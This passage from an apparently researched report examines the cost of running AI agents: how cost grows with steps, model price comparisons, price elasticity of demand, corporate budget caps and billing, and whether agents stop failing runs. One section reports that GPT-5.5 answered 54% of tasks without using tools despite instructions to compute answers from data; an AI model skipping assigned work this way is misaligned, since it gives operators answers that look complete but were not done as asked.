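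Smékal's experiment, which varied the descriptions of five problems from SWE-bench Verified, also gives a rough check on the claim that cost grows faster than the number of steps. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wants raised the number of steps to a solution by 16.4% and the cost by 29.7%. That is close to the 35% increase expected if cost grows with the square of the number of steps, though the agent may also have reasoned for longer at each step. The model's reasoning effort setting affected cost more than the description did, with the typical cost of a run rising from 12 cents at the lowest setting to 56 cents at the highest.

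The cost varies even when the same model works on the same problem. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and sometimes up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

The apparent difficulty of a problem also doesn't help much in predicting the cost. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a programmer. About 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

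Bai and colleagues then asked the models to forecast their own token use, letting each one inspect the code and run tests first. The forecasts correlated weakly with actual use, at 0.39 at best, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. All eight models guessed too low, especially for input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

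These errors make price less effective at limiting agent activity. The rule from the opening section, that an operator should act when the expected gain exceeds the cost, requires an estimate of the cost before the run begins. An operator who relies on the model's own estimate will start some runs that a correct estimate would have ruled out.

Measuring a task's cost works better than asking for an estimate. Smékal ran an unfamiliar problem once, for 11 cents, and combined the result with the pattern from other problems. This cut the typical error in predicting the problem's cost with other descriptions and settings from 161% to 36%. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that updates the forecast while the agent is running and accounts for the repeated input. An operator could use such a forecast to end a run early, but it comes too late to help decide whether to start one.

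### The same tasks with seven models

Sourati and colleagues compared what different models cost on the same 1,514 tasks, taken from five sets. The agents answered questions by searching files, databases, documents and the web. The costs below are for a single agent without compaction or other aids, at the list prices of 6 October 2026. The last column divides cost by accuracy, like the cost-of-pass of Erol and colleagues.

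| Model | Cost per task | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.46 | 69.6% | $12.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | 68.8% | $0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.49 | 61.3% | $2.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.39 | 24.6% | $1.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.34 | 21.4% | $1.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.095 | 21.0% | $0.45 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | $0.055 | 14.9% | $0.37 |

A task cost about 150 times as much with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on the list, as with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model. The ratio per correct answer is about 33, but even this overstates the small model's advantage, because it assumes that an operator can recognise a wrong answer and that each retry has an independent chance of success. In this study, running the same agent again fixed only 9% to 20% of the most common kind of failure, in which the agent had looked at the data and still reported a wrong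 value. On about half of the tasks, at least two of the three strongest models succeeded and at most one of the other four did, so the cheap models were seldom a real alternative for those tasks, whatever their price.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but Astra cost 14 times as much. Astra's price per token was only 2.5 times as high, so most of the difference came from Astra using more tokens. The actual gap may be larger, because the calculation includes discounts for cached text only for Astra.

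The average of $8.46 is also far from typical. Sourati and colleagues' token counts imply that Astra cost less than $3 a task on four of the five sets. On the fifth, where the agent has to follow clues back and forth between a database and the web, Astra must have cost about $28 a task, compared with a little over $1 for Opus. Astra answered 69% of those questions correctly and Opus 61%.

On DataClaw, a set of business questions, GLM-4.7-Flash lost much of its price advantage over Astra because it read about 1.9 million tokens per task, while Astra read 79,000. Astra's input tokens cost 167 times as much as GLM's at list price, but Astra cost at most six or seven times as much per task. Per correct answer, Astra cost at most about $1.20 and GLM cost 90 cents.

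The three OpenAI models appear to get much more expensive with each generation, from 9.5 cents a task with GPT-5.4 to 34 cents with GPT-5.5 and $8.46 with Astra. Some of this increase reflects token prices, which roughly doubled at each step. But GPT-5.5's cost is low partly because it skipped work. It replied to 54% of the tasks without using any tool, although it was instructed to compute answers from the data. Astra did the work, and its cost also includes some very long searches.

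### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of work?

People also give newer agents longer tasks, and there is a dispute over what those tasks cost. The dispute starts from the 50% time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced for METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model takes or how much it costs to run.

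In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents' time horizons had lengthened partly because developers were spending more on each task. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If tasks get three times longer each year and costs also triple, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents keep their position relative to human workers. If costs grow faster than task length, the best agents become less and less competitive, and METR's trend shows what agents can do whether or not anybody would pay for it.

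Ord took his cost figures from a chart in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. From each model's curve, he read off the lowest hourly cost and the hourly cost near the model's limit. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. METR could not just give Ord the cost of its tests, because it runs each model until more spending no longer helps, and often well beyond that point.

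| Model and length of task | Cost per hour of human work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, near its limit | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

The figures are costs per attempt, and a model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. If each retry had the same chance of success, completing a two-hour task with GPT-5 would cost $480 on average, twice the cost of a human engineer.

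Ord's data show that work gets much more expensive as a model approaches the limit of its ability. With GPT-5, a 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task cost $240, about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. If the number of steps rose in proportion to the length of the task, the growing history would raise the cost only about sevenfold. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the extra reasoning and failed approaches that a task near the model's limit involves.

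They give much weaker support to his other conclusion, that hourly costs are rising exponentially over time. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, but he didn't plot cost against release date, which he says a better analysis would do. Some of his figures conflict with a rising trend. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5 did longer tasks for less than half the cost ($240 for two hours, compared with $525 for an hour and a half). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, released roughly a year apart, had the same lowest cost of 40 cents an hour. Ord also suspects that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were several times too high. He calls his evidence moderate, which seems right for the link between cost and task length but too strong for the trend over time.

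Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it cannot show how the cost of an ability changes afterwards. Denain estimates very roughly that reaching a fixed level of ability gets five to ten times cheaper each year. If rebuilding a complicated website cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the cost at the faster rate would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Denain's reasons for the decline include distillation and better hardware, which the previous section covered, and models learning to reason more briefly.

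The reply rests on little direct evidence about agents. Its worked example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the output cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. That is a rate of about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Denain's range. The example compares only two models on one mathematics test, and it leaves out input tokens, which make up most of many agents' token use. Denain also concedes that distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and that a model below a certain size may never make a good general agent.

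McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this argument on longer tasks by comparing successive versions of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 on software, mathematics and medical problems. They also included results from hacking tests. Each run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, far more than most published tests allow. They found that newer models' gains came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from needing fewer tokens to reach a given score. On several of the tests, including FrontierMath and the hacking tasks, scores kept rising as models used tokens well beyond the usual limits.

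This result supports Ord's suspicion that part of the progress at the frontier has to be paid for again at every use. It doesn't test Denain's other mechanisms, because the study followed the most capable models of each family, not the small ones that later replace them. Newer frontier models may also differ from the ones it covered. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, achieves similar performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a 26% saving is small compared with the differences between models in Sourati and colleagues' study.

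Ord and Denain can both be right, because they hold different things constant. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches once further spending stops helping from the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Ord considers the cost of taking a new model close to its limit, while Denain considers what the same result costs later. As with the benchmark costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured, an operator whose work stays the same benefits from falling costs, but one who gives agents harder work whenever a better model appears may pay more per task every year.

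Denain cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that the high initial costs should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task. By Ord's figures, an agent costs between about 0.3% and almost 300% of what an engineer costs, depending on the model and even more on how close the task is to the model's limit. For an operator deciding whether to replace an employee, a fall from 10% of the human cost to 1% hardly matters, because the agent was already cheaper. It matters a great deal for work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as checking every file in an archive each night. The extra agent activity is therefore likely to come largely from such work.

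*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) compares the cost of agents and people on long, difficult work. It looks for the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR started the agents from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. Runs with two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, cost thousands of dollars and produced no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder, and were better value than a person up to a budget of around $3,000. Above that, the agents' progress slowed and human work was better value.

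With newer models, spending on agents for this task went from worthless to competitive within about a year, though only for small budgets. The estimate depends on a handful of runs and an uncertain figure for human effort. The price per token had little effect on the outcome. In most of the runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing time for the agents' experiments, which METR thinks they ran wastefully. If inference had been ten times cheaper, the total cost of those runs would have fallen by 9% to 27%.

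## Has cost limited how many agents are run?

Cheaper runs lead to more agent activity only if operators respond by ordering more runs. Evidence on whether they do has to come from how AI use changes when its price changes, and from companies that cut back when the bill grew too large, because prices alone can't show it.

### What a price cut does to use and spending

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, then

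new use / old use = (old price / new price)^ε

Spending is price times use, so it rises after a price cut only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. After a 75% cut, for example, spending rises only if people use more than four times as many tokens.

| Elasticity | Use after a 75% cut | Spending after a 75% cut | Use after a hundredfold fall | Spending after a hundredfold fall |
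|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | a quarter | unchanged | a hundredth |
| 0.5 | 2 times | half | 10 times | a tenth |
| 1 | 4 times | unchanged | 100 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times | double | 1,000 times | 10 times |

The last row is a case of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen sharply after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given task (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). For AI, the paradox would mean that reducing the computing needed per task leads people to use more computing in total. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if competition keeps prices equal to costs, this happens exactly when the elasticity is above 1.

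Cost can limit how many agents are run even if a study finds no Jevons paradox. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold fall in price would still multiply use by ten, while total spending would fall by 90%.

Nearly all the data measure tokens or dollars, not the number of agent runs. An agent that rereads a longer history uses more tokens even if the number of runs stays the same, and a company that moves to a cheaper model can spend less while starting more runs.

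### Budgets and cutbacks in 2026

Uber is the best-documented case of a company that found its agents too expensive. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that 95% of Uber's engineers were using tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and that the company used up its AI budget for the year in four months. That is about three times the planned rate of spending. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026).

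When the annual budget ran out, managers set a new, generous limit, and the agents kept working. Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated that an engineer who used two tools up to the cap would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of its American software engineers. A cap that high stops only the heaviest users, so everyone else can still run more agents.

The other well-known cases are weaker evidence. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that companies had turned to controlling costs by the summer, with Microsoft cancelling Claude Code subscriptions and Meta and Amazon shutting down internal leaderboards of AI use. But Microsoft owns GitHub, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) records that Microsoft had introduced Claude Code alongside GitHub's own command-line agent early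 in the year. Cancelling Claude Code could therefore have moved work to the in-house agent without reducing it. Closing a leaderboard removes a reason to waste tokens but doesn't limit useful work. The date of Meta's decision is also uncertain. Roytburg places it in May, but *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a Fortune article about it from 9 April.

The most direct evidence for companies in general is a global survey by McKinsey. *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that a fifth of the respondents said their organisations had constrained the use of AI because of its operating costs. In another McKinsey survey, 93% said that they had exceeded their AI budgets. The samples differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that many companies pay the excess when they go over budget instead of restricting use. The answers also don't show how much activity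 the constraints prevented, since a company that told its staff to use a smaller model could truthfully say that it had constrained use.

McKinsey advises companies on controlling AI costs, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. A survey by the FinOps Foundation, a professional body for people who manage technology spending, calls for the same caution. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites its finding that 98% of respondents now manage AI spending. Their job is to control such costs, so the figure is weak evidence about companies that don't employ such people.

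Roytburg reports that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, a drop of 41%. The figures come from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. The share of use going to frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some companies now set a mid-priced model as the default.

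The top 1% of firms by spending also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but prices fell faster, so the cut may not have reduced their activity. From the start of August, the average price paid fell by 22% for Anthropic's models and by 38% for OpenAI's. If the top spenders' prices fell by an amount in that range, they bought about 15% to 45% more tokens while spending 10% less. These firms still paid about $7,200 a month per employee, more than twice what Uber's cap allows for two tools.

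Companies can respond to cost without running fewer agents by switching to a cheaper model, and many still have room to switch. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can offer, handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter even though they cost six times as much as open-weight models. On Ramp's platform, only 3.6% of businesses used open-weight or Chinese models. Small developers react to cost sooner. By the end of March 2026, the average price paid on OpenRouter had fallen about 15% since the start of the year, according to the data company YipitData (2026), while businesses on Ramp were paying their highest prices of the year.

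### From flat rates to a meter

A stronger test would change the price of an extra step for many users at once and compare their activity before and after. GitHub's change to Copilot billing on 1 June 2026 comes closest to such a test.

The old plans had included some usage charges since mid-2025, when GitHub began charging for "premium requests", according to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing. But Jacobs writes in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing* that a request counted the same whether the user asked a quick question or left the agent working for hours. Extra steps within a request therefore cost the subscriber nothing, though extra requests could use up the allowance. Under the new system, GitHub charges input, output and cached tokens against a monthly allotment of credits at each model's list price (GitHub, 2026). One credit is worth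 one cent, and the $39 plan includes 7,000 credits.

An operator who weighs costs should respond to metering by shortening runs and choosing cheaper models. The number of requests could rise, since users no longer have a reason to pack a day's work into one request. Some users did economize. Jacobs quotes a developer who used only 161 credits in a productive day by asking for "very focused and deliberate changes". Others planned to take their work elsewhere, including one subscriber who intended to use up the month's credits in a week and then move to OpenRouter, according to a report from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reproduces. If many did so, Copilot's figures would overstate the effect of metering on total agent activity.

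*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in October that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled. The announcement covered July to September, the first full quarter under the new metered billing. Agent use evidently kept growing under metering, at least as measured by its value at list prices.

Whether it slowed that growth is unclear. Credits tied to tokens did not exist before June, so Nadella's figure can't be compared with an earlier one. All Copilot plans changed on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and GitHub introduced spending controls for individual users at the same time. New models and price cuts followed in July. A user who switched to a model that costs a fifth as much could run it five times as long for the same number of credits, so credits could understate the growth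 in activity.

Metered billing also left many users with free steps, because another step still costs the customer nothing until the included credits run out. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), GitHub gave business customers extra credits from June to August. On 1 September, the included amount fell from $30 to $19 per seat on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on the Enterprise plan, while subscription prices stayed the same. September would be the better month to study, because the included credits fell by 37% to 44% on a known date. The useful data would be weekly tokens and runs per seat around that date, separated by whether the customer had run out of credits.

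Other sellers have moved away from charging for computing. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* gives the example of Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, for which customers pay a fixed amount per resolved conversation. The customer then has no reason to care how many steps the agent takes. The seller pays for those steps and has to decide when further attempts cost more than the fee.

### Direct estimates of elasticity

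Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from prices and daily token use on OpenRouter. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which can make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To remove this bias, they compared companies that offer the same open-weight model at different prices, controlling for speed, the delay before the first token, and how much text the model could read.

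A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and allowing for lasting differences between those providers gave 1.11. The standard error of the last figure implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this elasticity could be above or below 1.

The elasticity of 1.11 includes switching between providers as well as new use. If one provider cuts its price and takes a rival's customers, it processes more tokens even when the total stays the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, and conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. Some of the measured response may not reflect users' decisions, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper providers. For identical models, 1.11 is a weak response, since customers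 who switch get the same model for less, and it suggests that many customers don't shop around.

The estimate is most useful as a rough upper limit on how much agent activity responds immediately to a price change. An elasticity of 1.11 means that halving the price slightly more than doubles use, and the true effect on the market is probably smaller. The estimate doesn't set a lower limit. It also comes from open-weight models, because the prices of closed ones hardly vary between providers, and from a marketplace that Nagle and Yue put at just under 1% of all paid inference. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

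Demirer and colleagues leave open whether the response is larger in the long run, since companies take time to decide what to use AI for. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens carried out with OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, but finds some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models. People built these models into many products and then ran them with longer inputs and more repetitions. Because the analysis compares different models, it can't separate the effect of low prices from other reasons those models were popular.

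A large discount in 2026 came closer to a test. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter sold two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut their list prices, which brought the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. The third model in the family, Sol, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the growth in daily tokens, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

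| Model | Price cut | Growth in tokens | Change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times | – |

Both discounted models pass the test for rising spending, which required more than ten times the tokens for Luna and more than two and a half times for Terra. But all three models had gone on sale only on 9 July, so the comparison starts from the weeks when customers were first trying them out. Use after the discount also fits poorly with a simple response to price. When the half-price offer ended, both models' prices doubled overnight, yet their combined use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer.

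Across the platform, the effect was small. The two models grew from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Even if all the extra tokens were new use, they raised the total by less than a tenth. OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of the gain in share came from other companies' models. That doesn't prove that customers switched, because a model can lose share while its use grows, and most rival developers' token counts rose, though Anthropic's did not. OpenRouter earns a fee on the traffic it handles. Its heading about the Jevons paradox goes further than its data, which include no spending figures.

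### What else has made use grow

Over longer periods, use has grown far more than these elasticities imply. The consultancy Bain, cited by Rogelberg, found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption rose by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending therefore nearly tripled. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would have multiplied use by about 2.1. Something other than price must explain the remaining factor of 2.6, unless the long-run elasticity is much higher.

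Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, cites an index from the data company Silicon Data as proof of the paradox. According to Rogelberg, the index shows that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, even though token prices had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. But the same two trends would appear if companies had bought more for reasons unrelated to price. Roytburg reports that in June, analysts at Citadel Securities noted that the index had started to fall.

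Better models probably explain much of the increase in agent activity. The average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, although the price of matching GPT-4's performance had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers spent much of the saving on better models. A better model at the same price is more likely to succeed, so more actions are worth attempting even though each attempt costs the same. A hedonic price index, which adjusts for quality, would count this improvement as a price cut, so whether the extra activity is attributed to price or capability depends partly on how price is defined.

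New model releases don't usually produce sudden jumps in use either. Demirer and colleagues plotted total tokens on OpenRouter against the launch dates of major models and saw no unusual rise after most of them. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Users of one Claude model mostly moved to its successor. If better models drive the growth, they do so gradually, as people learn which tasks to give them.

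Employers have also pushed staff to use AI whatever it costs. The most detailed example is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which reports that monthly spending on Claude Code at a company with a "2x" mandate for developers rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. This twentyfold rise in nine months suggests that cost was hardly a constraint there. The mandate may not explain all of the rise, because better models came out and developers gained experience during the same months. At companies with leaderboards that ranked employees by token count, an employee could even gain from wasteful use, since the employer paid the bill. Part of the cutback in the summer of 2026 may therefore have removed activity that managers had encouraged a few months earlier.

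A shortage of computing capacity would also limit activity. If providers have no spare chips, a price cut can't increase total use until more capacity arrives, and new capacity can increase use even if prices don't change. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz (2026) quotes the heads of Amazon and Nvidia on strong demand, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who describes cloud chips as sold out. Both men sell computing and Tunguz is a technology investor, but if they are right, low elasticities partly reflect limited supply. In Demirer and colleagues' data, providers tended to run more slowly when they had more requests, which is one sign of such limits.

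The price of a token does not yet matter much to most companies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, only 18% of American firms used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a survey by the US Census Bureau. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, attributes firms' automation decisions largely to the fixed costs of AI. These can include the costs of connecting an agent to a company's databases, setting its permissions and reorganising work around it.

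Fixed costs weaken the effect of computing prices on whether companies adopt agents. Suppose a company has 100,000 tasks a year for an agent, each worth $1 before computing costs. If computing falls from 20 cents a task to 2 cents, the yearly gain rises from $80,000 to $98,000. If the company must recover its integration cost within a year, the price cut changes its decision only when that cost is between $80,000 and $98,000. At $60,000 it would have gone ahead at the old price, and at $150,000 it still wouldn't. Once a company has paid for the integration, each further run has to cover only its own costs. Cheaper computing is therefore likely to add more activity at companies that already use agents than at new adopters.

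## Does the bill stop an agent that is getting nowhere?

Uber's agents used up a year's budget in four months before managers set a limit. A single run that makes no progress can waste thousands of steps in a day. It ends only if the agent gives up or the person paying notices. The stopping rule in the opening section describes when a rational agent would give up, but today's agents show little sign of following such a rule.

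### Do agents give up by themselves?

The programming experiment by Bai and colleagues included 230 problems that all eight models solved and 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading.

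An agent can reasonably spend more on failed runs than on successful ones, because a run ends as soon as it succeeds but otherwise continues until the agent gives up. In the opening section's example, an agent that weighs its chances gives up after 43 failed steps, while its successful runs average about 15 steps, so a failure takes almost three times as many steps as a success.

The stronger evidence is that the models ranked much the same in token use on the problems they solved and the problems they failed. This looks more like a general tendency of each model than a response to the problem. Among the costlier models, about half of the file views and edits on the solved problems repeated an earlier action on the same file, so an operator can't treat repetition as a sure sign that a run is stuck.

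Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models notice that they are failing. They recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, programming and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and, after every step, asked it either to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. In runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

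The warnings were late but still useful. Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have cut short 37% to 58% of the failed runs and saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models could recognise many of their failures when asked, but an agent's loop doesn't normally include the question. The savings don't count the tokens used to ask after every step, and a model might answer differently during a live run than in a replay.

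Whether an operator should install such a stop depends on the price of computing. Suppose that 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. Early stopping would save $14 to $32 and lose 1.6 to 4.2 successes. If the models that save the most also lose the most successes, as the study's false-alarm rates suggest, the operator saves about $8 for each success lost. The stop is then worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $8. If a run cost one cent, the threshold would fall to eight cents, and most operators would do better to let the agent continue.

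Training can improve a model's judgement, at least on familiar tasks. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at distinguishing feasible cases from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But skill in estimating budgets carried over poorly. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached on the first.

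### Does it help to show agents their budget?

Some developers show an agent its remaining budget while it works. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web research agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and how many they had left. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The last column divides cost by accuracy.

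| Calls allowed per tool | Counter shown | Searches used | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 30 | no | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| 100 | no | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10 | yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

With a limit of ten calls, the counter made the agent more accurate but also more expensive, so each correct answer cost about the same as without it. The counter saved money only in comparison with the agent that had 100 calls and no counter, which was about as accurate but cost almost 50% more.

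Without the counter, the agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it judged that it had found the answer or was stuck. Some agents therefore give up on their own, possibly too early. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit further, the agent with the counter used the extra calls and became more accurate, while the agent without it stopped improving. The counter thus makes an agent more careful with a small budget and more persistent with a large one. If operators respond to lower prices by setting larger budgets, agents that can see their budget will run longer.

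Other results are mixed. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested a system for allocating a fixed number of tool calls and tokens with three models. The system helped unevenly, and a larger budget did not always improve the result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied how seven models decide when to use a web search or a calculator. The models responded inconsistently to information about cost, sometimes in ways that made their results worse, and often exceeded budgets stated in their instructions. Several called the calculator on nearly every multiplication problem, including ones they could solve without it. Six of the seven were open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may keep to a budget better.

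Anthropic offers a similar counter for several of its Claude models. Its documentation page, *Task budgets*, describes the feature as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may go over the budget to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop with a partial result. Such a refusal is one of the few cases in which an agent responds to cost before spending anything, but it responds to the developer's budget rather than the price.

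The number also differs from what the operator pays for. Anthropic's counter includes each piece of text once, however often the agent's software sends it again. In the earlier example with 2,000 new tokens a step, a run of 50 steps uses 100,000 tokens of the task budget, while the software sends 2.55 million. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts even less. Under its instructions to the agent, only text that the agent writes counts toward the budget, so an agent could stay within the budget and still run up a large bill by reading.

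### Loops that nobody has limited

If the model doesn't stop on its own, the software that runs it may stop it. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool indefinitely, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Common agent frameworks, the ready-made software many developers build on, offer step limits, but developers had sometimes left them out, set them ineffectively or attached them to the wrong part of the program.

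In a project called Bisheng, the program calls the model again whenever the model requests another web search, and adds each request to the history it sends with the next call. The loop ends only when the model stops requesting searches.

Only 0.7% of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined were affected, but their method looks for missing limits in the code. It can't find an agent that repeats useless work inside a loop with a generous limit, a problem that may be more common. The faulty loops it does find may never have run out of control.

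*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026, drawn mostly from problem reports that users filed on GitHub. The incidents occurred in 21 separately developed pieces of software, but Khan looked only for overruns, so the catalogue can't show how often they happen. In a typical case, a program keeps retrying a failing call, at a few cents per attempt, until the total reaches thousands of dollars.

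### How late the bill arrives

A bill can stop an agent only after somebody has seen the bill. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* states that a programmer using Claude Code with an ordinary pay-as-you-go account has "No hard stop; the account is charged for what it uses." *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an Anthropic guide to a newer feature that pauses a run at a set cost, gives the example of a coding agent that retries a faulty test until morning. Without a cost limit, the operator finds out about the retries from the invoice.

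Cloud companies add a delay of their own. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that cost data from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can arrive up to 24 hours late, and AWS's budget alerts rely on the same data. If an agent spends r dollars an hour, the alert is set at B dollars and the data arrive D hours late, then the alert comes after

B/r + D hours

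and by then the operator owes

B + r·D dollars

Suppose the alert is set at $100, the billing data are 24 hours late, and a stuck agent spends $50 an hour. The alert arrives after 26 hours, when the bill has reached $1,300. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper and the agent works at the same speed, it spends 50 cents an hour. The alert then arrives after 224 hours, or more than nine days, with the bill at $112. The operator loses far less money, but the agent takes almost nine times as many steps before the alert arrives.

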